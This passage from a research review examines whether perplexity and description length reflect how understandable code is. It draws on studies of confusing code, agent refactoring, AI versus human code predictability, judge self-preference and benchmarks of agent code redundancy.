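Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2025), in *How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?*, used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B to calculate the perplexity of 72 pairs of confusing and clean Java snippets. They compared the results with Bergum and colleagues' recordings of eye movements and brain activity (EEG) from 24 programmers reading the snippets. About 600 milliseconds after looking at a confusing pattern, readers tend to show a brain response that also occurs when a sentence ends in an unexpected but sensible way.

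Among the confusing snippets, this response tended to be stronger for patterns in which the model's peak token perplexity was higher. The rank correlation was 0.47, where 1 means both measures rank the patterns identically. Among the clean snippets, the correlation was only 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero.

Perplexity also separated the confusing versions from the clean ones better when measured within the pattern (an effect size of 0.45 for the token with the highest perplexity) than when averaged over the whole snippet (0.25). Abdelsalam and colleagues expect snippet-level scores to become less reliable as code gets longer. Their detector, which looks for peaks in perplexity, found 64% of the known confusing patterns. It discards peaks at names and types, but description length includes them. These names and types often come early in a snippet, when the model has little context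 for predicting them.

The confusing version is often shorter, so counting tokens can make it look better. Description length is a somewhat better measure. In one illustrated pair, the average perplexity is 20 for the clean version and 26 for the confusing one, or about 4.3 and 4.7 bits per token. If the confusing version had 40 tokens, its description would take 188 bits. The clean version would have a shorter description if it had up to 43 tokens, but a longer one if it had 44.

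### Average perplexity over a whole method

Some older evidence suggests that average perplexity matters to readers. Abdelsalam and colleagues cite an experiment by Casalnuovo and colleagues in which people saw different versions of code snippets that did the same thing. Participants answered questions more slowly and less accurately when the version had higher perplexity.

Rong, Sefidi Esfahani and colleagues (2026), in *Can Perplexity Serve as a Cognitive Signal for Code Understandability?*, looked for the same relationship in three existing datasets. In the first, 63 developers and students read Java methods from open-source projects and answered questions about them. In the second, students predicted the output of short Python and JavaScript functions. The third contains changes that reviewers suggested to make Java code easier to understand, all of which the projects accepted. The researchers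 scored the code with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B.

| Data | Items | Average perplexity | Peak perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about Java methods | 50 | correlation 0.183 (p = .204) | correlation 0.234 (p = .102) |
| Predicting output | 20 | correlation 0.259 (p = .270) | correlation 0.325 (p = .163) |
| Accepted changes | 171 | fell in 47.4% | fell in 43.9% |

A positive correlation means people found high-perplexity code harder. All four correlations are positive, but none is statistically significant. With only 50 methods, a correlation of 0.183 is compatible with a true value from about −0.1 to 0.44, so perplexity could still be moderately related to understanding.

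The accepted changes are stronger evidence against average perplexity. Perplexity would plausibly identify the improved version roughly 40% to 55% of the time, which is at best slightly better than chance. This test is also the most like refactoring, because it compares two versions of the same code. But a reviewer's approval is closer to a preference than to a measure of comprehension, and nobody tested whether the new versions were easier to read.

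Rong and colleagues give three reasons why the relationship at single tokens doesn't carry over to whole methods. One is that a few tokens have very high perplexities. When they sorted tokens into families, such as variables, literals and types, the token at the 95th percentile of a typical family had a perplexity about 75 times the median. Some of the highest perplexities were at conditions and loops, which might well confuse a reader, but others were at type names, literals and separators.

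Such peaks affect description length less, but the effect is still large. A token with a perplexity of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, roughly as many as 135 tokens that the model gives a 95% probability each. If a rare constant appears in two refactorings of the same program, its contribution largely cancels out when they are compared. New function names don't cancel out because each refactoring has its own, and their perplexity can be high for reasons unrelated to difficulty.

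People also disagree about which code is hard. On 25 of the 50 Java methods, between 40% and 60% of the answers were correct, so these methods were neither clearly easy nor clearly difficult. The same was true of 8 of the 20 output-prediction tasks. Removing these items didn't produce a reliable correlation, although it left only 25 methods and 12 functions to test.

Third, the result depends on the scoring model. Rong and colleagues tried nine models on the items where readers mostly agreed. For the Java methods, the correlation between difficulty and median token perplexity was positive with every model, ranging from 0.12 to 0.30. For the output-prediction tasks, it was negative with every model and reached −0.64 with DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B. Twelve functions are too few to conclude that surprising code is easier to understand, but a good measure should at least give the same sign on both datasets.

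### Average surprise and total length

These results concern only the average surprise per token, which is one component of description length. A refactoring can also shorten the description by removing tokens, even if the remaining tokens are no more predictable.

In Librarian's results on competition programs, about two-thirds of the compression, measured on a logarithmic scale, came from having fewer tokens and one-third from lower surprise per token. If average surprise is unrelated to understanding, the one-third is not evidence that the code became easier to understand, but this does not affect the part that came from having fewer tokens.

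Code with fewer tokens isn't always easier to understand, as the atoms of confusion show. The comprehension datasets mostly test code in isolation, but someone reading `staff.py` after refactoring has to know what `read_rows` does, from its name or by opening another file. To test factorisations, researchers would need to give people the programs and the library together, then ask them to explain or change something. Rong and colleagues suggest calculating surprise over meaningful units, such as expressions and conditions, and correcting for a token's position. That might improve a measure of local confusion, but it wouldn't show whether a library has the right functions.

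### Choosing a helper for programs not yet written

When programmers create a function, they usually expect to use it again. Retrospective compression ignores this expectation and picks the functions that most shorten the programs already written. Hernandez Cano and colleagues propose that people instead choose abstractions prospectively, by considering what later tasks are likely to need. After tasks *c*₁ to *c*ₜ, a prospective learner would choose the set of helpers

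$$\mathcal{H}^* = \arg\max_{\mathcal{H}}\ \mathbb{E}_{P(P^* \mid c_1,\dots,c_t)}\big[\mathrm{CU}(\mathcal{H}, P^*)\big]$$

Here *P*\* is the set of all solutions, including those to tasks that haven't arrived yet. CU is the compression utility defined earlier, a helper's size multiplied by the number of programs that use it. 𝔼 is the average over possible futures, weighted by their probability given the tasks so far.

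Suppose the shop has written four programs and can keep one helper. All four contain the 30-token block for reading a file. Three also contain a 45-token block that calculates discounts for the summer sale. The shop expects to write four more programs that all read files. The sale is nearly over, so each new program has a one-in-four chance of needing the discount block.

| Helper | Uses so far | Score so far | Expected uses in all eight programs | Expected score |
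|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discount block (45 tokens) | 3 | 135 | 4 | 180 |
| Reading block (30 tokens) | 4 | 120 | 8 | 240 |

The discount block is the better choice under retrospective compression, and the reading block is better under prospective compression. The second result depends on the forecast, because the discount block would be better under both criteria if the chance that a new program needs the discount were above about 58%. The existing code contains some evidence about the future, but the sale's end date might appear only in an email.

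### What people saved in a pattern-building task

To find out which criterion describes people better, Hernandez Cano and colleagues recruited 60 people to build black-and-white patterns on a 10-by-10 grid. Participants started with six simple shapes, such as a diagonal line and a square border, and seven operations, such as adding two shapes or reflecting one. They could save any intermediate result as a helper and reuse it in later patterns. Helpers were labeled with small pictures instead of names. Half the participants worked through one sequence of tasks, or curriculum, and half through another.

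The first curriculum had 14 patterns, most of which built on an earlier one. For instance, the third was the second with black and white swapped. Saving finished patterns was therefore a good strategy, and a learner could do well by compressing past solutions.

The second curriculum had 16 patterns in groups of four. Each group combined a hidden shape, such as a diagonal cross, with simple shapes in four ways: adding one, subtracting one, keeping only the overlap, and adding one to the inverted hidden shape. The researchers chose the patterns so that deriving one from another in the same group was never shorter than building it from the hidden shape. The best thing to save was usually the hidden shape, which was never itself a target.

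They compared people with six computer models:

| Model | What it saves |
|---|---|
| Search without a library | Nothing |
| Retrospective compression | The parts that most compress all solutions so far |
| Greedy learning | Each finished solution |
| Probabilistic learning | Random steps from each solution |
| GPT-5.2 without history | Python functions it chooses to write |
| GPT-5.2 with history | The same, but it also sees earlier patterns |

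The first, third and fourth models couldn't finish both curricula. Search without a library ran out of computing budget by the seventh pattern of the first curriculum and the ninth of the second. People built 92% of the patterns correctly in the first curriculum and 82% in the second. They needed about four steps per pattern, while programs that used only the basic shapes needed about nine.

The main test was how well the saved helpers compressed the whole sequence, including patterns that hadn't appeared yet. In the first curriculum, people and retrospective compression both came close to the best possible helpers chosen with hindsight. In the second, people still did, but retrospective compression and both versions of GPT-5.2 did worse.

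This is good evidence that people's choices went beyond compressing what they had already seen. It is weaker evidence that people forecast future tasks, because Hernandez Cano and colleagues didn't build a prospective model and show that it made the same choices. People may also save shapes that look simple and complete, and the hidden shapes may have looked that way. The GPT-5.2 models were meant to represent such preferences, but a language model writing Python functions from grids of zeros and ones may not capture people's sense of a good shape.

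The researchers also pooled the participants' libraries. At each point, they took the helpers saved most often, keeping as many as the average library contained. This filters out mistakes, but an individual participant's library may have compressed the sequence less well than the pooled one. The number of participants is also unclear, because an appendix excludes nine for not engaging with the task, while the main results still give 30 for each curriculum.

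Visual patterns are very different from software, where a helper has a name, may contain bugs and needs maintenance. But the experiment suggests a plausible reason why a programmer might reject the factorisation with the shortest description. Librarian's score covers only the programs being rewritten, so it leaves out other things a programmer may know, such as that the sale ends next week. An agent could use the same information if it had access to the project's plans.

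### Models refactoring healthy and unhealthy files

In *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans*, Borg, Tornhill and colleagues (2026) asked whether models edit code more safely when it is also easy for people to work with. They assessed the code with CodeHealth, which scores files from 1 to 10 according to faults such as deep nesting and overlong functions. Two of the four researchers work at CodeScene, the company that sells the metric. In earlier work, the group found that CodeHealth matched human judgments of maintainability better than competing metrics.

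The researchers took 5,000 Python solutions to competition problems, half of them "healthy" (a score of at least 9), and told models to refactor each one for maintainability. The table shows the percentage of refactored files that failed the original tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Code, which ran on the same model, refactored only 1,000 files because of the cost.

| System | Healthy files broken | Unhealthy files broken |
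|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.0 | 53.5 | 62.8 |
| Gemma 3 | 44.3 | 59.4 |
| GLM-4 | 39.9 | 50.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 35.9 | 47.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 19.3 | 27.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.2 | 16.0 |
| Claude Code | 3.8 | 5.2 |

The first five models broke healthy files significantly less often than unhealthy ones. The differences for the two Claude systems are in the same direction but could be due to chance. Claude Code's failure rate is low partly because it often only renamed variables and tidied the formatting. All these models date from 2025, and the results suggest that, at least for this task, healthy code helps less as models improve.

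CodeHealth was also a weak predictor for individual files. Borg and colleagues trained simple decision trees to predict failures from CodeHealth, perplexity and file length. The trees scored between 0.54 and 0.57, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. CodeHealth contributed most to each tree, followed by perplexity.

Perplexity had almost no relationship with CodeHealth. Healthy files had slightly higher median perplexity under Gemma and gpt-oss, slightly lower under GLM and Qwen, and about the same under Granite. This agrees with the results of Rong and colleagues, although this study compared perplexity with another metric rather than with readers' understanding. Nearly all the files had the same fault, a function with several separate blocks of nested code. The study therefore provides little evidence about duplication between files, where the choice of a shared library matters most.

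A later experiment by Hagatulah and colleagues suggests that the worst files are also the hardest to repair automatically. CodeHealth reports helped their agent improve fairly healthy files without breaking them. For files that scored below 4.9 in C++ or 7.1 in Python, the reports reduced its success rate, mainly because it attempted larger changes, which broke more tests.

### Whether factored code helps agents make changes

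Adding a feature to a large project is a more typical task for an agent than refactoring a single file. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (Trivedi and Schmitt, 2026) tested whether cleaner code makes such tasks easier. Trivedi and Schmitt both work at SonarSource, which sells a tool for finding faults in code. They made a cleaner and a messier version of each of six repositories and wrote 33 tasks to carry out on both. The two versions of each repository behaved the same way. For three repositories, an agent made the messier version by moving code from helper functions back into their callers, copying logic and adding unused code. For the other three, an agent made the cleaner version by cleaning up the original.

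Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted each task ten times on each version. It passed 91.3% of the hidden tests on the cleaner code and 92.1% on the messier code, so cleaner code didn't make it more successful. But on the cleaner code it used 7.1% fewer input tokens and reread files it had already edited 34% less often. On tasks that involved several modules, the reduction in input tokens was 10.7%.

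On tasks that involved one large, complicated function, it used slightly more tokens with the cleaner version and opened 11% more files, because the cleanup had spread the logic over more places. Two tasks show when extracting functions helped:

- In BCEL, a Java library for working with compiled code, two functions several hundred lines long chose what to do for each kind of instruction. The cleanup replaced each one with a short function that called about ten named helpers. The agent could search for the helper it needed, and it used 35% fewer input tokens.
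- In Genie, a system for running data-processing jobs, the cleanup added helpers around the main logic but left that logic as it was. The agent used 8% more input tokens.

Of the two cleaner BCEL files, one was about the same size as before and the other was larger, since each helper needs its own definition. A measure of length might therefore have shown no improvement, or even a loss. The benefit seems to have come from names that let the agent find the right place, which fits LILO's finding that a language model did worse with unnamed functions. The new version might be more predictable under a scoring model, but Trivedi and Schmitt didn't calculate description length.

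Single results like these are quite noisy. Across ten attempts at the same task on the same code, the highest input token count was typically about 2.5 times the lowest. The cleaner version needed fewer tokens on 16 tasks and more on 11, excluding six control tasks.

Comments also affected the results. On the three repositories where an agent had undone the factoring, tasks in the original versions took 1% more, 1% more and 29% fewer input tokens than in the messy ones. Trivedi and Schmitt then removed redundant comments so that both versions had similar amounts, and ran five new attempts per task. This time, tasks in the originals took 18%, 8.5% and 31% fewer input tokens. The adjustment involved a lot of manual work, so the exact figures are uncertain, but they suggest that long comments can hide some of the token savings from well-factored code.

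### What makes inherited code hard for an agent

*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents build on agent-written and human-written code. The researchers removed the bodies of some functions from real projects and had agents write new ones. Both the agents' functions and the human originals passed the existing tests. The same agent then tried to fix a bug or add a feature, starting once from each version. Success rates were usually lower on the agent-written code, by up to 13.1 percentage points.

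The researchers examined 405 cases in which the agent succeeded on only one of the two versions. They compared the rewritten functions with the originals on cyclomatic complexity, Halstead volume, number of lines and a measure of nested logic. None of these differences predicted which version the agent would fail on. A change in how the code checked its inputs or handled errors was predictive, raising the odds that the agent would succeed only on the human version by a factor of 1.83. For instance, an agent's function might return an empty value where the human's raised an error. However, a judging model traced only about a fifth of the failures it examined to such a change.

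The agents had to keep the original function names and parameters, so the two versions that Patel and colleagues compared had different contents but divided the code in nearly the same way. Their result seems to count against any measure based on size, but a measure of factorisations might still be useful where the division differs.

*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents with more freedom, using 100 sequences of three changes from the histories of Python projects. For the second and third changes, an agent started either from the developers' earlier work or from its own. Its task completion rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when it built on its own work.

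Most of this disadvantage came from errors already in the inherited code. Two-thirds of the agents' own starting points failed tests from an earlier change. When the inherited code passed all those tests and didn't already solve the next task, agents did about as well as on the developers' code (2.7 points better, with a plausible range from 0.5 worse to 6.1 better). For these agents, passing the earlier tests mattered more than any difference in structure that the experiment could detect.

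Structure may matter more over a longer period. For a typical change, the developers edited only 17 lines in one file, and each sequence ended after three changes. Three changes this small are unlikely to produce much of the duplication or awkward abstraction that a library is supposed to prevent.

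## How agent-written code differs from human-written code in description length

When an agent refactors code that a person wrote, both the structure and the author of the code change. The scoring model may assign higher probability to the agent's phrasing, so a lower description length could be due mostly to the change of author and have little to do with the library.

Comparing human and AI code for the same task, with no refactoring involved, gives some idea of how large this effect could be.

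### Two versions of the same function

In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) collected 787,562 human-written Python, Java and C functions from open-source projects, each with a docstring describing what it does. They gave each function's docstring and first line to DeepSeek-Coder, Qwen2.5-Coder and an OpenAI model (GPT-3.5 for Python and Java, gpt-oss-20B for C), and asked each model to write the rest.

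| Language | Lines, human | Lines, AI average | Cyclomatic complexity, human | Cyclomatic complexity, AI average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 12.8 | 6.6 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Java | 14.1 | 7.8 | 3.7 | 2.2 |
| C | 26.4 | 11.4 | 6.0 | 3.3 |

The AI functions were about half as long as the human ones, so their total description length would probably be much lower under almost any scoring model. But Improta and colleagues think the models mostly saved lines by leaving out things such as error handling, unusual cases and input checks. They analysed the code without running it, so the two versions of a function may not do the same job. DeepSeek-Coder returned no code for 19,612 of the Python functions, and an empty output has the shortest possible description.

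The size of the gap also depends on the model. When the researchers gave gpt-oss 2,000 of the Python and Java tasks that GPT-3.5 had already done, it wrote longer functions than GPT-3.5 had. Newer models may be even closer to human length.

The results for predictability were less uniform. The researchers measured it with n-gram models, which predict each token from the few tokens before it. They trained a separate n-gram model on 90% of each author's code and calculated the surprisal per token on the other 10%, repeating this until all the code had been tested. With five tokens of context, DeepSeek-Coder's code was the most predictable in every language, at 4.31 bits per token in Python. Human Python averaged 5.06 bits, and GPT-3.5's was the least predictable of the four at 5.26. In Java, the code from all three LLMs was more predictable than human code. In C, Qwen2.5-Coder's code and human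 code were almost equally predictable.

The ranking became much clearer when the researchers replaced every name and literal value with a placeholder for its role, such as "variable" or "function". Human code was then the least predictable in all three languages. In Python it took about 0.95 bits per token, compared with 0.82 for GPT-3.5 and Qwen2.5-Coder and 0.75 for DeepSeek-Coder. GPT-3.5's varied names had hidden a structure more repetitive than that of human code.

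This step removed roughly four-fifths of the surprise in human Python, so an n-gram score for ordinary code mostly measures its names. The remaining structural difference is consistent, but it isn't evidence of better abstraction, because short functions that follow the same few templates would also produce it.

These comparisons used a separate model for each author, trained on that author's code. Librarian uses one model to score everything, and Improta and colleagues also tested how well a model trained on one author's code predicts another's. Models trained on AI-written Python gave human Python a perplexity of 88 to 89, or about 6.5 bits per token. Under a model trained on GPT-3.5's code, a 100-token function would take about 526 bits if GPT-3.5 had written it and about 650 if a person had. The person's function, unchanged, would take about 506 bits under a model trained on human code.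 Models trained on human code predicted AI code much better than models trained on AI code predicted human code.

### Scoring with a neural model

A neural scoring model like Librarian's might rank the code's authors differently from an n-gram model. A neural model can use a variable name from several lines earlier, which an n-gram model with five tokens of context can't. Repeated names probably make up much of the n-gram score, and they should add far less to the neural score.

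Improta and colleagues also discarded comments and whitespace before scoring, while a language model that reads ordinary source code has to predict both. *Between Lines of Code* (2024) found that machines write more concise and predictable code than people and use a narrower range of tokens, and that the difference is most pronounced in style, such as the use of whitespace. The n-gram results may therefore omit some of the strongest signs of authorship.

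A neural model may also have trained on the kind of code it is scoring, which is one reason Improta and colleagues give for not using one. This could easily be true of Librarian's scoring model, Qwen 2.5 7B. It belongs to the same family as Qwen2.5-Coder, and any text gathered from the web in recent years probably includes some written by other models.

An experiment on prose suggests that two measures of description length can rank human and machine text in opposite orders. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (Creanga and Dinu, 2026) scored 200 samples of human and machine text with GPT-2 and also compressed them with gzip, a standard compression tool. The machine text was more predictable to GPT-2, with an average perplexity of 30.2 against 40.0 for the human text. But gzip compressed the human text more, to 54.1% of its original size, compared with 58.7% for the machine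 text.

Gzip uses only repetition within a text to compress it, while GPT-2 can also predict phrases that are common in other texts. Creanga and Dinu suggest that language models write more predictable continuations but use a wider vocabulary than people do. Code may not follow this pattern, because in Improta and colleagues' data the models used only 85% to 88% as many distinct tokens as people did.

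Studies on detecting machine-written code are more relevant to this question. *One Size Does Not Fit All* (2024) tested language-model perplexity as a way to tell AI solutions from human ones. It measured success by AUC, the chance that the detector ranks a random AI solution as more machine-like than a random human one, so guessing scores 50%. Perplexity scored 90.4% in C and 92.1% in C++. In a breakdown by length, it scored 87.8% on solutions over 50 lines and 69.8% on those under 20.

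These detectors presumably treat low perplexity as a sign of machine authorship. If so, the AI solution would usually have lower perplexity under a scoring model, whatever its quality. The human programs in MiniCode average 87 lines, within the range where the signal was strong. But they are in Python, and the researchers found detection harder in high-level languages because people and models both write concise code that relies on the same packages. The AI solutions also came from models that are now at least two years old.

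Measured description length also depends on the scoring model. *The Fools are Certain; the Wise are Doubtful* (2025) scored code in many programming languages with several models and found that median perplexity varied by model. A given model ranked the languages in mostly the same order on a second collection of files. A ranking of authors might be less stable across models, since the author whose code most resembles the training data could differ from model to model.

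### Models judging their own code

A language model asked to choose the better of two programs may prefer code that resembles its own. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), models compared solutions to short Python problems with authorship hidden. Claude picked its own solution over DeepSeek's 76% of the time, but Gemini, which had written neither, also picked Claude's 70% of the time.

Documentation probably explains much of this. Claude's solutions were documented and DeepSeek's were terse, and DeepSeek itself preferred the other model's solution in every pairing. After normalisation removed surface features like these from the code, no model showed a significant preference for its own work.

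A judge's bias can therefore be the opposite of a scoring model's. The judges favored documentation, but every word of it adds to description length. Using a language model to check whether description length picks good refactorings could produce disagreements caused only by comments.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether judges favour their own output because it is familiar, using perplexity to measure familiarity. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the self-preference ratio was still 1.48 among the quarter of outputs that each judge found most predictable. A ratio of 1 would mean no self-preference, so familiarity doesn't account for all of the bias.

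A side result matters more for description length. A model's own writing usually has low perplexity when the same model scores it. The judges' own outputs were so rarely among the less predictable ones that the researchers couldn't get reliable figures for those cases. If Qwen 2.5 scored a refactoring by another Qwen model, the agent would probably start with an advantage.

A model may rate its own work higher partly because that work is better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) accounts for this by comparing the judge's score with an independent "gold" judgment of the same answer. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) makes a similar comparison for code, using test results as the independent standard. If a judge accepts 80% of a model's functions and only 70% pass their tests, the bias is 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1.

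The same correction is hard to make for description length. Tests can't measure the quality of a factorisation, so the independent standard would have to be something like programmers' preferences or the effort of making later changes. Without such a standard, the best available check is to find where a fall in the score comes from.

### What lowered the agents' scores in MiniCode

An appendix to the earlier version of *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design* contains enough data for such a check. It gives the token count and description length of eight clusters of human-written competition programs, with 30 programs in each, before and after three agents refactored them. If *L* is the description length and *T* the number of tokens, the description-length ratio splits into two factors:

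$$\frac{L_{\text{after}}}{L_{\text{before}}} = \frac{T_{\text{after}}}{T_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{L_{\text{after}}/T_{\text{after}}}{L_{\text{before}}/T_{\text{before}}}$$

The first factor is below 1 if the code has fewer tokens, and the second is below 1 if the average token is more predictable. Kovačič and colleagues don't report the second factor, so the figures for it below come from dividing their published averages.

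| System | Description-length ratio | Token ratio | Surprise-per-token ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Sonnet 3.7 | 1.07 | 1.40 | 0.77 |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4 | 0.77 | 0.985 | 0.78 |
| codex-mini | 0.87 | 1.02 | 0.85 |
| Librarian | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

Librarian's figures cover ten collections, so the comparison with the agents is approximate. The change in token count ranges from a one-third decrease to a 40% increase, while surprise per token falls by 15% to 23% in every row. Only Librarian got much of its compression from using fewer tokens. By contrast, Sonnet 4 reduced description length by 23% but token count by only 1.5%.

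The ratio can be misleading. In one of Sonnet 3.7's clusters, the code grew from 14,087 tokens to 17,345 and its total cyclomatic complexity rose from 376 to 429, but its description length fell by 12%, so the formula would count it as compressed. The code also passed slightly more tests than before.

### The case of codex-mini

Codex-mini seems to have done almost nothing when refactoring. Cyclomatic complexity and the share of tests passed did not change in any of the eight clusters. The token count rose by 230 to 234 in each cluster, or about eight tokens per program, which is roughly enough for a line that imports a library. New functions would normally have raised the total complexity, so the agent probably moved little or no code into a library.

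The description length fell by 13%. The reduction was oddly similar across all eight clusters, ranging from 1,633 to 1,889 units (probably nats), or about 59 per program. It was 1,755 in the cluster with the fewest tokens (9,088) and 1,763 in the cluster with the most (17,693).

A fixed gain per program fits an effect of context. The scoring model reads the refactored programs after a library but the originals without one, and even a short piece of code at the start could make a program's first lines much easier to predict. If codex-mini had made the code more predictable throughout, the gain should have been about twice as large for a cluster with twice as much code.

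This is an inference from totals, because the appendix doesn't print the refactored code. A fixed difference in how the researchers prepared the two sets of files for scoring would produce the same pattern. Either way, the gain can't have much to do with abstraction. Codex-mini's style is also an unlikely explanation, because restyling 240 programs is unlikely to have added the same number of tokens to every cluster.

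The codex-mini results can therefore serve as a makeshift baseline for the original code scored under the same conditions as refactored code. Sonnet 4's average description length is 10,293, compared with 13,366 for the originals and 11,609 for codex-mini's nearly unchanged versions. Measured against codex-mini's versions instead of the originals, Sonnet 4's ratio rises from 0.77 to 0.89, and more than half of the apparent compression disappears. Sonnet 3.7's ratio rises from 1.07 to 1.24. The same correction would raise Librarian's ratio from 0.53 to about 0.61, still a large reduction, though its collections are different and its longer libraries may help the scoring model more.

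### Style and tokenisation

Sonnet 4's code still has about 8% lower surprise per token than codex-mini's. The difference could come from better names and cleaner divisions, or from a style that is more common in the scoring model's training data. Competition programmers write quickly and often use short names, whereas a language model tends to rewrite such code in a conventional form.

All twelve refactored programs that Kovačič and colleagues print follow one such convention. They put their code in a function called `main` and end with the same two lines, which call `main` when someone runs the program. Those lines are so common in Python that they take very few bits. Adding them to a program lowers its surprise per token and barely lengthens its description, but doesn't help anyone reuse the code.

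Tokenisation could also distort the two factors, since the appendix doesn't specify which tokeniser produced its token counts. If it wasn't the scoring model's own, part of the apparent drop in surprise may come from how the counting tokeniser splits the new names. The description-length ratio would stay the same, because the scoring model uses its own tokens for both versions. Tokenisation is an unlikely explanation for codex-mini's result, since its code hardly changed.

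These problems affect comparisons with the original code more than comparisons between candidates. When Librarian ranks eight refactorings of the same three programs, the same model wrote them all and each comes with a library, so much of the effect of style and context should cancel out. The preference studies used refactorings of this kind, so a ratio of 0.77 against human originals needs other support.

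### Controls that would separate the causes

A few more measurements would show how much of a fall in description length comes from abstraction. The simplest is to place an irrelevant library before the original programs, such as functions for handling dates before programs that find routes. The library gives the scoring model evidence that the text is Python but contains nothing the programs can use, so only the programs' own tokens should count.

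One could measure the effect of style by having the agent rewrite each program separately, with instructions not to share code between programs or change how each is divided into functions. Each rewrite would have to pass the same tests as before, and would be in the agent's style but keep the original factorisation. The table uses invented numbers to show how the measurements would fit together.

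| Version of the code | Description length | Ratio to the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Original programs | 1,000 | – |
| Original programs after an irrelevant library | 900 | 0.90 |
| Restyled programs after the same library | 800 | 0.89 |
| Refactored programs with their shared library | 720 | 0.90 |

The overall ratio here would be 0.72, but the shared library would account for only the last step, a 10% reduction. The separation is imperfect because an agent may find it hard to restyle a function without improving it, and because a relevant library helps the scoring model in ways that an irrelevant one doesn't. Placing the real library before the original programs would show roughly how large the second problem is.

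Replacing names with placeholders is another useful check. If an improvement disappears when the names are replaced, the factorisation probably didn't cause it. This replacement removed the inconsistencies between languages in Improta and colleagues' data and the self-preference in *Style, Not Self*. The ordinary score is still needed because good names are part of a good abstraction, and LILO's language model did worse when its library lacked them.

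The last control is to repeat the scoring with models from several families, including at least one unrelated to the agent. Adding an n-gram model trained only on code from before language models were common would take little compute. It would have its own bias towards human habits, but if a refactoring scores well with both kinds of model, the score is less likely to be due to whether an agent or a human wrote the code.

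### Redundancy in programs that agents build up over time

The differences so far mostly favour AI code, which is shorter and often more predictable. But agents tend to do worse at the scale of a whole program. When agents refactored MiniCode's larger repositories, they usually increased the description length, and agents that build programs in stages accumulate a good deal of repetition.

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy et al., 2026) has 36 programming problems, split into 196 checkpoints in total. At each checkpoint, the agent receives a new requirement and must extend its earlier code without seeing the tests or its previous conversation. In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches source code. The first version handles only Python files, the second adds JavaScript and C++, the third adds searches by code structure, and the fifth adds three more languages. An agent that ties its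 first version closely to Python will later have to rewrite a lot of code or copy it for each new language.

The researchers measured two kinds of decline. Verbosity is the share of lines that either duplicate the structure of other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Structural erosion measures how far a program's complexity has collected in a few large functions. Each function *f* has a mass

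$$\text{mass}(f) = \text{CC}(f) \times \sqrt{\text{lines}(f)}$$

where CC is cyclomatic complexity, and erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 20 and 100 lines, and ten functions with a complexity of 3 and 16 lines each. The large function has a mass of 200 and the small ones have 12 each, so erosion is 200/320, or about 0.63.

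For comparison, the researchers measured 473 Python repositories on GitHub, from hobby projects to major frameworks. They also tried a prompt that listed faults for the agent to avoid.

| Code | Verbosity | Erosion |
|---|---|---|
| 473 repositories | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| All agents | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5.5 with the list of faults | 0.21 | 0.21 |

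Verbosity rose during 75.5% of the agents' attempts, and erosion rose during 77%. Most of the extra verbosity came from copying. Structural duplication grew by 96%, while the density of wasteful patterns grew by only 0.3%. In one case, Opus 4.7's `main` function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints. It repeated the same two branches for each of seven command-line options, and the agent never moved them into a helper.

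A shared function would remove this kind of repetition, so the repetition seems to be good evidence that agents neglect abstraction when they work without guidance. The comparison with human repositories is less reliable. Orlanski and colleagues based some of the 137 patterns on wasteful code they had seen agents write, which makes the measure more likely to flag agents' code. The repositories are also established projects of many sizes, while the agents wrote new programs. A commit may change very little, whereas every checkpoint adds a feature, so we would expect agents' code to decline faster per step even if agents were as careful as people.

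The results also vary a lot between models. Verbosity scores fell across successive OpenAI models, from 0.50 for GPT-5.2 Codex to 0.32 for GPT-5.5, but rose slightly for Claude Opus, from 0.43 for version 4.5 to 0.48 for version 4.7. When given the list of faults, GPT-5.5 came close to the repositories' average verbosity and had less erosion, but the share of checkpoints it fully solved fell from 14.8% to 9.2%. Redundancy in agent code therefore looks like a default that developers can partly change.

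*SlopCodeBench* didn't calculate description length, but this measure would probably miss much of the redundancy, because copies within a single program add little to it. With the invented figures used earlier (1 nat for a new token and 0.05 for a copied one), adding 400 copied tokens to a program of 1,000 new tokens would increase its description length by only 2%. The repetition in the `main` function's seven pairs of branches might barely increase the description length, although a count of duplicated lines would detect it.

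### What agents try to fix when they refactor

Refactoring could remove this repetition later, but agents seldom give that as their reason for refactoring. Horikawa and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to classify the main purpose of 3,461 commits in which agents refactored Java code, and compared the results with Kim and colleagues' earlier survey of Microsoft developers.

| Main purpose | Agents' commits | Developers' survey |
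|---|---|---|
| Maintainability | 52.5% | 11.7% |
| Readability | 28.1% | 25.7% |
| Reuse | 4.6% | 12.9% |
| Duplication | 1.1% | 13.7% |

Only about 38 of the agents' commits were mainly about duplication. The difference from the developers is large, but the two columns measure different things. The developers described why they refactor in general, while the classifier assigned each commit a single purpose based on its message, the title of the proposed change and the types of edit it contained. "Maintainability" is also vague enough to cover the removal of duplicates. When Horikawa and colleagues checked the classifier against human annotators, 6 of the 16 disagreements involved that category.

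The agents' edits resembled people's more closely than their stated purposes did. Changes confined to function bodies made up 27.6% of the agents' refactoring operations and 24.4% of those in an earlier study of human refactoring. Moving a block of code into a new function, the operation closest to the shop's `read_rows`, accounted for 3.0% of the agents' operations. The agents' most common operation was renaming a variable, at 7.6%, compared with 3.3% for people.

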